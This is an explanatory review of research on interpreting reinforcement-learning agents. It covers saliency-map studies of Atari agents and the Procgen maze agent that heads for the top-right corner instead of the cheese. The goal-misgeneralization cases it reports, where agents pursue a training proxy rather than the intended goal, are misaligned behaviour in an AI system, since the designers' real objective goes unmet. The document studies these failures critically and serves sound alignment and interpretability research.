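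Another approach is to compare the same frames with and without a coin. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* replayed one path through a maze with different objects at the target and found that a channel's activation depended on the object. In CoinRun, replacing the coin with another object of similar size would help separate a response to coins from a response to any small change in the picture.

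If a probe or a comparison of frames revealed a coin signal, the next step would be to remove or strengthen it, as Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw signal. If altering a signal that reliably marks the coin had no effect on the agent's moves, the network would be encoding the coin but the actor would not be using that signal. If careful probes could not recover the coin from any layer after a certain point, the network would probably have discarded the information there.

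## Atari agents: how far saliency maps can be trusted

In CoinRun, the critic's saliency map highlighted the end wall, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict where the agent would stop. Researchers have drawn bolder conclusions from saliency maps of agents that play Atari 2600 games. These old console games, which include Pong and Breakout, became the standard testbed for deep reinforcement learning.

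### How the maps are computed

The main kinds of saliency map differ in how they measure a region's effect on the network's output.

Early maps of Atari agents mostly used gradients. For each pixel i, the map shows the size of ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes when only that pixel's brightness xᵢ changes slightly. Gradients take little compute, and *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) still uses them. It counts a pixel as "attended" if its gradient, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.1. But a tiny change to one pixel rarely corresponds to anything in the game, and gradient maps are often hard to read.

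For that reason Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region at a time. For a frame I and a location (i, j), they computed the altered frame

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M.

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out around it, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The saliency of the location for the actor is

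S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ(I, i, j))‖²,

where π lists the actor's raw scores for all the actions, before the network turns them into probabilities. The critic's map uses the squared change in its estimate instead. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position less certain, and the formula measures how much that uncertainty changes the output.

To compute object saliency, a program finds each object by comparing the frame with stored templates, paints over the whole object with the background colour, and records how the network's estimates of the actions' values change. Attention saliency requires an agent whose network weights the parts of the picture as part of choosing an action. In one design that *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the current state of the agent's memory generates queries, which the network uses to produce the saliency map. Researchers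 can't apply this method to an agent already trained without attention, because the attention has to train along with the rest of the network.

A bright region in any of these maps means that the output is sensitive to that region, but the map doesn't show what the network uses the region for. The blur formula also squares the difference, so an alien looks equally bright whether blurring it makes the agent more or less likely to shoot.

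### Why the maps look like explanations

In a video of an agent's saliency maps, the bright spots move with objects on the screen, much as a player's eyes would. A viewer who knows the game can easily assume that the spots show what the agent is watching, and then that they show what it is trying to do.

Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to study their Pong agent, which won more than 95 per cent of its games, often with a shot that the computer opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But in the maps, the agent's paddle was bright before the shot and the ball was not, so they concluded that the agent was instead executing a precise sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. However, the ball may have been dark because the agent had a memory and the blur affected only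 the current frame, so the network could still have estimated the ball's position from earlier frames.

In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted a single alien shortly before the agent shot it, so the agent appeared to be aiming. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above it and scores quickly. The critic's map highlighted the far left of the wall and continued to do so for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

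Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how often researchers tested their interpretations of saliency maps. In 11 of 90 papers, they found a total of 46 claims about agents that relied on these maps. In all 46, researchers treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only 3 claims, none of which was among the eight from Greydanus and colleagues' paper.

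Some claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that it hadn't. Tests supported all 3 of the claims that were checked. In one test, researchers added a pellet next to a route that a Ms Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent went past it, as one would expect if it had memorized the route. The survey shows that most claims were unchecked, but not how many were wrong.

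### Changing the game instead of the pixels

A game keeps a hidden state, such as the positions of objects, the score and the remaining bricks, and draws each frame from it. Blurring a patch changes the frame but not the state, so it usually produces an image the game could never draw. The network hasn't trained on such images, and its response to them may reveal little about how it plays.

Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets a researcher edit the state and then draws the new frame itself. They distinguish three kinds of change:

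- A distortion changes pixels but not the game state. Most saliency methods do this.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the state but keeps the concept under study, as when a mirrored wall of bricks still has a tunnel.
- A "fat-hand" change alters the state and the concept together, as when moving the player to a new position also changes which enemies are a threat.

They also propose that a claim about saliency should state that a set of concepts X is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a representation R, resulting in a behaviour B. For example, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, resulting in paddle moves that send the ball towards it. Unlike "the agent focuses on the tunnel", this claim gives a prediction that a researcher can test by changing the state while preserving X and checking whether the saliency and the behaviour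 still occur.

Atrey and colleagues trained agents without memory using A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and tested three claims of this form on them. They repeated the tests of the two Amidar claims below with gradient, blur and object saliency maps.

In one Breakout frame, the saliency map was bright around a tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks. It did not, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel was less salient to the left and more salient to the right.

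This refutes the claim that the agent responds to tunnels wherever they are. The agent may still respond to tunnels in certain places. If it usually digs in the same place, its training doesn't separate "tunnel" from "that part of the wall", much as CoinRun's training doesn't separate the coin from the end of the level. The test also measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball after the tunnel had moved, so it left the claimed behaviour untested.

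In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's character. One explanation was that the agent used the score to tell where it was on a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, fixed it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They played 50 games in each condition and followed the first 1,000 steps.

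The agent played worse, typically because it died early, and how much worse varied from one change to another. The saliency of the score, however, stayed close to its usual course throughout. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even at 0.274, one quantity accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02 for blur maps and at most 0.286 for gradient maps. According to the study's text, all but one of the object correlations are statistically insignificant, but in its table all are significant except the one for the fixed score. With 1,000 time steps, even a very weak correlation can pass a significance test, so the size matters more here.

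The maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing it harmed the agent's play. But the score's brightness on the maps doesn't show how the agent was using it, because the brightness was nearly the same whether the agent played well or badly. The result also doesn't show what the agent had learned. It could have used the score to guide its route or memorized a table that pairs scores with moves, and both would fail when the score is wrong.

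In Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed brighter on the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot threats. But over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the enemies' saliency had no consistent relation to their distance from the player. When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations for the five enemies were between −0.063 and 0.039.

In the blur maps, closer enemies were somewhat more salient during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for all five enemies. Most of this pattern disappeared when Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions directly, and only one enemy kept a weak relation of −0.126. Something else that varies during play, such as the player's location, may have produced the original pattern. The result refutes the idea that brightness measures threat, but an agent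 could still avoid enemies well without their saliency rising as they approach, and the researchers did not test avoidance separately.

All three tests assume that the saliency of a learned concept should stay about the same when the concept does. But a network might represent tunnels in a way that depends on their position and still use them sensibly. The tests also cover only two games and one kind of agent. The researchers say they chose the games and agent arbitrarily because their subject was the method of explanation. They recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

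### Agents with a planted hint

In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues knew what the saliency maps should show. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move that a strong expert agent considered best, and trained agents to imitate the expert. They trained control agents in the same way but with random hints. By the end of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout.

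The experiment has the same structure as the coin problem. In training, both the hint and the state of the game indicate the expert's move, and the score doesn't show which one the agent relies on. Here the saliency maps did show it, and non-experts could use them too. Of 31 students who watched the two Breakout agents, 35.5 per cent picked the control agent as the more robust before seeing the maps, and 58.1 per cent did afterwards.

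The test by Greydanus and colleagues is good evidence that a saliency map can expose reliance on a cue with its own region of the screen. It is weaker evidence about the usual situation, in which nobody knows the cue in advance. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, and that they had inserted the feature themselves. A map also shows only locations, so if two cues occupy the same pixels, like the colour and shape of one object, the map highlights the same place whichever cue the agent uses.

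The study's work on weak agents is closer to the use that Atrey and colleagues recommend. The maps suggested that a weak Ms Pac-Man agent was tracking corridors and ignoring the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that it had no explicit penalty for being caught.

### Scoring the maps pixel by pixel

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on four games, using 1,000 frames from each game. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward for each available action and have no separate actor.

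Huber and colleagues first checked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that stays the same under this treatment can't be showing the reasons for the agent's choice. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed surprisingly little when the output layer became random. Huber and colleagues traced this to the formula, which adds up changes in the scores of all actions. When they counted only the action the agent chose, the maps depended much more on the learned weights.

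The next test, insertion, starts with every pixel of a frame hidden and uncovers 84 at a time, from the most salient to the least. If the saliency map is right, the network's output should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered. The hidden pixels can be black or random noise, and the output can be the estimated value of the situation or the "advantage", which is how much better the chosen action is than the alternatives. The table gives average areas for Ms Pac-Man. Of the methods compared, occlusion covers square patches with a plain colour, SARFA counts only changes specific to the chosen action, and RISE averages over many random masks.

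| Output and hidden pixels | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, black | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Value, noise | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

Results varied widely between frames, but occlusion's scores clearly depended on how the pixels were hidden. Occlusion, which used black patches to make its maps, was the best method for value when the hidden pixels were black, but did worse than a random map when they were noise. When it used grey patches instead, its score on noise rose to 2.98 and its score on black fell to about the random level. No method did well on every measure. Huber and colleagues conclude that the maps show sensitivity to a particular kind of damage to the picture, which supports the complaint that pixel changes are a poor substitute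 for changes in the game.

The difference between value and advantage also matters for Amidar, where most of the methods regularly highlighted the displayed score, but SARFA didn't in any map the researchers looked at. A score can be salient because it helps the network estimate future reward, whether or not it affects the choice of action.

### Masks trained to pass the test

More recent methods train a second network to produce the map. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, built one called VisionMask. For each possible action, it outputs a mask of numbers between 0 and 1. Training favors a mask for the chosen action if the agent still chooses that action when it sees only the pixels the mask keeps, and is closer to indifferent between actions when it sees only the rest. Training also penalizes large masks and leaves the agent unchanged.

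VisionMask did much better than the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. In Ms Pac-Man, the agent chose the same action from the masked frame 98.7 per cent of the time with VisionMask and 46.1 per cent with the blur method. VisionMask also did better on insertion (62.8 against 14.2) and on deletion (17.0 against 39.1), which removes the most salient pixels first and where a lower score is better.

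These scores measure whether the highlighted pixels alone lead the agent to the same action. Atrey and colleagues asked whether the agent has learned a concept such as "tunnel" and acts on it in changed conditions. Even perfect scores on every ordinary frame would not be enough to show that. The comparison also favours VisionMask, because its training objective is similar to the measure of success. *Learn to Rank* (2026), a method for image classifiers, goes further and trains directly on the insertion and deletion tests. When a method is trained on a test, a high score on it is weaker evidence about anything the test doesn't measure.

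Zuo and colleagues included some examples that resemble changes to the game. In Seaquest, VisionMask highlighted a shark behind the submarine, and when they removed the shark, the agent stopped firing. In the driving game Enduro, removing the car in front made the agent accelerate. The game could draw a frame without a shark, so this is better evidence than a blur. But these are selected single frames, and they show what the agent did next, not how it would continue to play. In a separate study with 63 participants, over 89 per cent found the maps helpful for understanding the agent. This doesn't measure accuracy, because people can find a wrong explanation helpful.

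*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) also uses a deletion test, but runs it over a whole task, for robots that act on images and instructions. It removes the highest-ranked parts of the input, restarts the robot's policy from the same situation, and records whether the robot still completes the task. On this measure, its rankings did better than rankings based on how much each part affects the immediate action. Keeping only the top-ranked parts recovered little, with a score of 0.104, compared with 0.017 for a ranking made by removing one part at a time. The method tests behaviour more directly, but it still hides information from the policy rather than changing the situation itself.

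None of these benchmarks can compare a map with the true reasons for an agent's choice, because nobody knows those reasons. Maier and colleagues propose starting with a system that people understand completely. They rebuilt the Atari console as software through which one can compute gradients, and it reproduces all 64 supported games exactly. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen was zero everywhere. This is because the console sets the cannon's position in whole steps, which a gradient can't register. A smoothed version correctly put all of the effect on the cannon. A gradient map can therefore miss a real influence completely, but the work so far covers only the console and no trained agent.

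### Maps tied to behaviour

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) give a better answer to Atrey and colleagues in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They summed saliency over each object, averaged it over a fixed set of frames, and tracked it through training, rather than interpreting single frames. They then changed the game to see whether the differences in saliency mattered.

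The researchers trained ten agents to play Breakout with each of four algorithms. Bricks received about 60 per cent of the saliency in agents trained with two value-based algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20 per cent in agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to complete failure at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The difference in brick saliency also appeared with three other ways of computing the maps.

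Another experiment used a version of Pong with a second ball, which only some agents earned reward for hitting. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, agents mostly went for the ball that had received more saliency. Agents that had earned nothing for the second ball still sometimes played it, in line with the saliency it had kept. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change the preferences, so the agents weren't choosing by colour. The saliency maps alone couldn't have shown this.

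These tests measure play over whole games or repeated choices, so they address the objection more directly than insertion scores do. The Breakout evidence is still limited, because the four algorithms fall into two groups that differ in more than their brick saliency, and another difference could explain why one group is fragile. The result also doesn't show what the DQN agents use the bricks for. The agents might aim at the bricks, use them to estimate the remaining reward, or fail to recognize the game when a large part of the screen changes colour. Distinguishing these possibilities would take further changes to the game or edits to the network's activations.

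## Mazes with the cheese always in one corner

In Maze, another Procgen game, a mouse must reach a piece of cheese. A program generates mazes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, with exactly one route between any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode. In the ordinary game, the cheese can be in any free square. The agent sees the whole maze at every step, so it never has to explore to locate the cheese.

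Langosco and colleagues changed the training mazes so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner, an experiment Evan Hubinger had suggested. They then tested the agent in mazes with the cheese placed at random. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. As in CoinRun, an object and a position had coincided on every training level, and the agent went to the position when the two were separated.

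### Widening the region

Next, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region at the top right, with sides ranging from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but agents kept using position as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner had become an imperfect guide to the reward.

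When the cheese is placed anywhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right, a mouse that ran to the corner square and stopped there would miss it in most large mazes, so training discouraged that policy. Training did not discourage going to the top right first and then looking for the cheese, because that works in every training maze. It fails only when the cheese is outside that region.

Training was also more varied than the size of the region alone indicates. In any maze no larger than the region, the cheese could be anywhere, so the agent with a 15-by-15 region had trained on many mazes with no restriction on the cheese's position. Even this agent occasionally missed the cheese in tests.

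Abdel Sadek and colleagues added variety differently, using their own version of the game in which the cheese was in the top-left corner in most training levels and anywhere in the rest. Standard training kept producing corner-seeking agents until the levels with cheese anywhere made up about 10 per cent of the total, whereas 2 per cent had greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. They also tested single agents on 122 levels that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with a larger share of varied levels handled more of the positions, so an agent can learn to seek the cheese in some places and still ignore it in others.

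### What the 5-by-5 agent does when it has to choose

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) closely studied one agent from the series, the one with the 5-by-5 region. They also edited its activations to change where it went, but their behavioural results came from watching it play.

In many mazes the cheese is on the way to the top-right corner, so the agent's moves don't show which of the two it is heading for. Mini and colleagues therefore used only mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region.

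This agent is a well-known example of goal misgeneralization, yet it reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In these mazes, the cheese was outside the region where training had always put it. The agent's success rate over all test mazes is presumably higher, since this figure leaves out the mazes where the cheese was on the way to the corner. The description "ignores the cheese and goes to the corner" fits the agents with the smallest training regions much better. Those trained with 1-by-1 and 2-by-2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 area.

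Some of the 71.4 per cent may be due to luck. Mini and colleagues recorded whether the mouse reached the cheese, not which way it turned at the decision square. Because episodes last up to 500 steps, a mouse that went to the corner first could have come across the cheese later. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that even an agent moving at random in a simplified version of the maze usually reached a goal object before time ran out. A run with invisible cheese, like the invisible-coin baseline in CoinRun, would show how much luck contributes in the full-sized mazes.

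### Predicting the choice from three distances

Mini and colleagues used logistic regression to find out what the choice depends on. This method multiplies each measurement of a maze by a coefficient, adds the results, and converts the total into the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese. They fitted the coefficients on 80 per cent of the mazes and checked the predictions on the remaining 20 per cent.

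The analysis started with 11 measurements, many of which overlapped. When measurements overlap, a coefficient can change sign depending on which others are in the regression, and such a coefficient is weak evidence about the agent. The coefficients for three distances kept the same sign across 2,000 random splits of the data. The table gives each distance's coefficient and the regression's prediction accuracy without that distance.

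| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. Mini and colleagues trust the signs of the coefficients more than their sizes.

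With all three distances, the regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes. Always guessing "reaches cheese" would be right in 71.4 per cent, so the regression removes a little over a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the agent picks its moves at random according to the policy's probabilities.

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. An earlier forum post by the same team, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues, 2023), illustrates this with two mazes. The mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but skips a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner in the other.

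### Does it matter how close the cheese looks?

Cheese that is close in a straight line can still be a long walk away. For an agent that maximizes discounted reward, only the length of the walk should matter, because each step delays the reward. It is therefore unexpected that the coefficient for straight-line distance stays negative after the regression accounts for path length. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates pursuit of it. Since the mouse can see the cheese from anywhere, this would be an effect of how close the two are in the image, not of the cheese coming into view.

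Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had proposed testing for this effect before the work began, so the idea did not come from looking at the data. But the evidence is thin. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese are strongly correlated, at 0.886, so each can largely substitute for the other. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers prediction accuracy by 0.7 of a percentage point, or about 37 mazes in 5,239.

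Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, reported that leaving out straight-line distance made predictions no worse in a second batch of 10,000 runs. They had low confidence in the straight-line effect, and Turner regretted making it a headline result. The later paper states that its conclusions held on a second set of 10,000 mazes and doesn't mention this exception, although it describes the effect more cautiously in its appendix than in its main text.

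Hand-edited mazes produced similar results. When the team lengthened the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became reliably less likely to turn towards the cheese. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for each of the 13 agents in the series with a region of 3 by 3 or larger, using about 550 mazes per agent. Path length and the distance from cheese to corner had negative coefficients in every agent. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine agents, zero in three and positive in one.

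A follow-up on the same network, *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), removed all the walls and compared the policy's moves with and without cheese. The cheese changed the mouse's moves when it was nearby but hardly affected them when it was far away. Linear probes on each layer's activations could still detect whether the maze contained cheese, with perfect accuracy in most layers and about 90 per cent at the policy output. The network therefore encodes distant cheese even though it barely affects the mouse's moves. This supports the idea that cheese attracts the mouse locally, but without walls, cheese that is close in a straight line is also close by path, so the experiment can't show which distance matters. The agent had also never trained in a maze without walls.

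There is good evidence that the agent's pursuit of the cheese depends on how far it has to walk to get there and on how close the cheese is to the corner. It may also depend on how close the cheese looks, but that is only a plausible guess.

### Several goals or one?

Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several context-dependent goals, meaning goals that influence its moves more in some situations than in others. The idea comes from shard theory, which hypothesizes that reinforcement learning gives an agent a collection of separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each strongest in situations like those in which it led to reward. In training, this agent earned reward by moving towards cheese that was near both the mouse and the corner. A cheese shard should therefore be strongest when the cheese is near both, and the regression found roughly that.

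The paper argues that features of the maze predict the choice, so the agent does not choose between its goals at random. But the agent could still have a single fixed preference. A shopper who weighs price against distance will use different shops from different starting points without any change of goal.

The simplest fixed preference, which gives the cheese one value and the corner another and discounts both for delay, doesn't fit the results. With the same discounting as in CoinRun, a walk 20 steps longer lowers the value of the cheese by only 2 per cent, which would rarely change the agent's choice unless the two values were almost equal. This preference also doesn't explain why cheese would be worth more near the corner when the walks are the same length.

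Grietzer and Turner suggest a better version. In it, the agent gets some value on every step for being near the top right and extra value for being on the cheese's square, discounts the future, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Cheese near the corner would then be worth more, because the mouse could get both kinds of value at once, and cheese a long walk away would be worth less. This accounts for the two well-established effects but not for the effect of straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which is the one most in doubt. Grietzer and Turner expect such models to fail once someone works out their predictions in detail, but they think the models deserve a fair test.

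Grietzer and Turner point out that choices at decision squares can't show whether the mouse has one fixed preference or a cheese-seeking tendency that switches on near the cheese, because each choice records only one moment in a maze. A mouse with a fixed preference should stick to its plan as it moves. A mouse whose cheese-seeking switches on nearby might set out for the corner and then turn toward the cheese, even though the maze hasn't changed. Telling the two apart requires comparing the policy's moves at many squares of the same maze.

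Describing the agent as having two goals is a simplification, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the top-right corner. The team first dismissed these cases as exceptions, then decided that the agent's goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right". *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* found that in an empty maze without cheese, the policy favoured the top-right corner only when the mouse was near an edge or another corner. In the middle it had no clear direction. This counts against the agent having learned a general rule of moving up and to the right, which would be the maze equivalent of what the CoinRun actor learned, although the lack of walls may have disrupted its usual behaviour.

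### Or not enough skill?

A commenter under Grietzer and Turner's post thought the network was too weak to support conclusions about goals, and predicted that a more capable agent would find the cheese. On this view, the mouse misses distant cheese because it can't work out the route.

A team member replied that the network reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, as did a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer. This shows that the network was large enough for the training mazes, where every route ended at the top right. It doesn't show that the network could reach an arbitrary square, and the team member conceded that networks of this type are badly suited to searching for paths. The pair of detours is better evidence against the explanation that the network lacked skill. A mouse that can make a four-square detour should be able to make a two-square one, so something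 other than the difficulty of the route explains the difference.

The two also disagreed about how well a different algorithm, DreamerV3, would do. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on that model's representation of the situation. Neither person had run the experiment, but the commenter offered even odds that DreamerV3 would reach the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes after the same training. The team member would have been somewhat surprised by that, and very surprised by more than 99 per cent.

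The commenter also predicted that a slight change to the training, such as putting the cheese in either of two corners, would produce an agent that nearly always found it. The team member doubted that most slight changes would be enough, but thought that scattering 25 possible cheese positions across the maze might be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later changed only the training levels and their agents learned to seek the cheese, which favours scattering.

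## Moving a maze agent's target by editing its activations

Watching the mouse can't show how the network represents the cheese's location, so Mini and colleagues examined the activations of the same agent, the one trained with the cheese always in a 5-by-5 region. They found activations that change with the cheese's location, then edited them to see whether the mouse would go somewhere else.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

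The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. Mini and colleagues studied a layer about halfway through, which has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations, so the layer has 32,768 activations. At this depth, an activation depends only on the pixels in its own region of the image. A channel is therefore a coarse map of the game's 25-by-25 grid, with each activation covering an area about one and a half squares wide and tall.

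The team put the cheese in different places in the same maze and compared the channels by eye. In 11 of the 128, a patch of positive values moved with the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the activations are usually about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere.

A channel that tracks the cheese's location might not affect the mouse's behavior, or might also carry other information. Mini and colleagues tested this with a method called resampling. They ran the network on one maze, but replaced the values of the 11 channels at this layer with values recorded in a different maze before the later layers ran. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the mouse's behavior should not change when the new values come from a maze with cheese in the same place. Values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were in that other place.

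Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the channels' values came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11 per cent when they came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Even a perfect location signal would not change the action every time, because the old and new locations may call for the same move, and the mouse may ignore the new location, just as it often ignores real cheese. When the values came from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse mostly went to the top right. The action sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little information about something else, perhaps the walls.

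A second measurement was less favourable. In 30 mazes, the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square, and repeated the test with 11 other channels picked at random.

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location changed the effect of overwriting the cheese-tracking channels, but not the others. However, overwriting the cheese-tracking channels still had about 70 per cent of its full effect when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. That is more than one would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than they expected. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large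 influence on the mouse's moves, and that the average doesn't distinguish many trivial changes from a few important ones. The results at decision squares, where a change matters most, fit the second explanation.

### Changing one number

The simplest edit sets a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times the value that cheese normally produces there. The team chose this size by trying several on one maze. The edit leaves the weights and the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. With the edit in place, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation, though this did not work for every location.

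To measure how well it worked, Mini and colleagues used the normalized path probability. If the policy gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n moves along the shortest path to the target, the score is their geometric mean:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose a target is three steps away and the policy gives the moves along the path to it probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability of making all three moves is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, and the score is the cube root of that, 0.6. Taking the root prevents distant squares from scoring low just because the path to them has more steps.

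The team removed the cheese and targeted every free square in turn. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0.

These scores are not success rates. If every move on a 20-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target about once in 6,000 attempts, or once in 1,400 if the probability were 0.695. The mouse can also reach the target after pausing or turning back, so its real chance of getting there is much higher than these odds. One member of the team guessed, without calculating the rates, that edits to all 11 channels would bring the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time.

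The edit raised the score for targets at every distance from the route between the start and the top-right corner, but the score was lower for targets further from that route. The edited mouse is therefore still drawn to the top right as well as to the new target, just as the unedited mouse is drawn to both the top right and real cheese.

Moving the real cheese to the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must have ways of tracking the cheese besides the 11 channels. Another possible explanation is that the edit poorly reproduces the effect of real cheese. Real cheese changes several neighbouring activations by normal amounts, whereas the edit changes one activation per channel, and by far more than normal in channel 55.

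### Adding and subtracting whole patterns

The team's other edits use steering vectors, which change all the activations in the layer at once. To make a "cheese vector", they ran the network twice on the same maze, with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese present and once without it. The vector is the difference between the two sets of activations:

V(m, c) = A(m, c, start) − A(m, no cheese, start).

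Here A stands for the layer's 32,768 activations, m for the maze's walls and c for the cheese's position. When the mouse is at some square x, the edited activations are

A′(m, c, x) = A(m, c, x) + α × V(m, c).

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it. At the starting square, subtraction must work because the two terms with cheese cancel, so the later layers receive exactly what they would have received without any cheese. Once the mouse moves, the activations differ from those used to compute the vector, so subtraction is no longer guaranteed to produce the activations of a maze without cheese.

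In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the effect did not come from disturbing the network in general. Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese.

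Adding the vector did not strengthen the agent's pursuit of the cheese, which is evidence against the vector representing a general desire for cheese. Grietzer suggested that it instead represents the presence of cheese in a particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese from the network, while adding it would only supply information the network already has. This explanation predicts that a vector made in one maze will work in another if the cheese is in the same place, regardless of the walls. The team found that it does, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, subtracting the vector also produced the same moves as removing the cheese from the image. In a few it did not, so the explanation is a good approximation but incomplete.

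To check whether the cheese vector worked only in this network, Turner tried it on the other 14 maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He had given an 80 per cent probability that it would visibly work on at least seven of them, and it worked on nearly all. The agent whose training cheese was always in the corner square never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. The agent with the 2-by-2 region went out of its way too rarely for a clear result. In the agent with the 6-by-6 region, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze, so the asymmetry between adding and subtracting the vector may not hold for every network.

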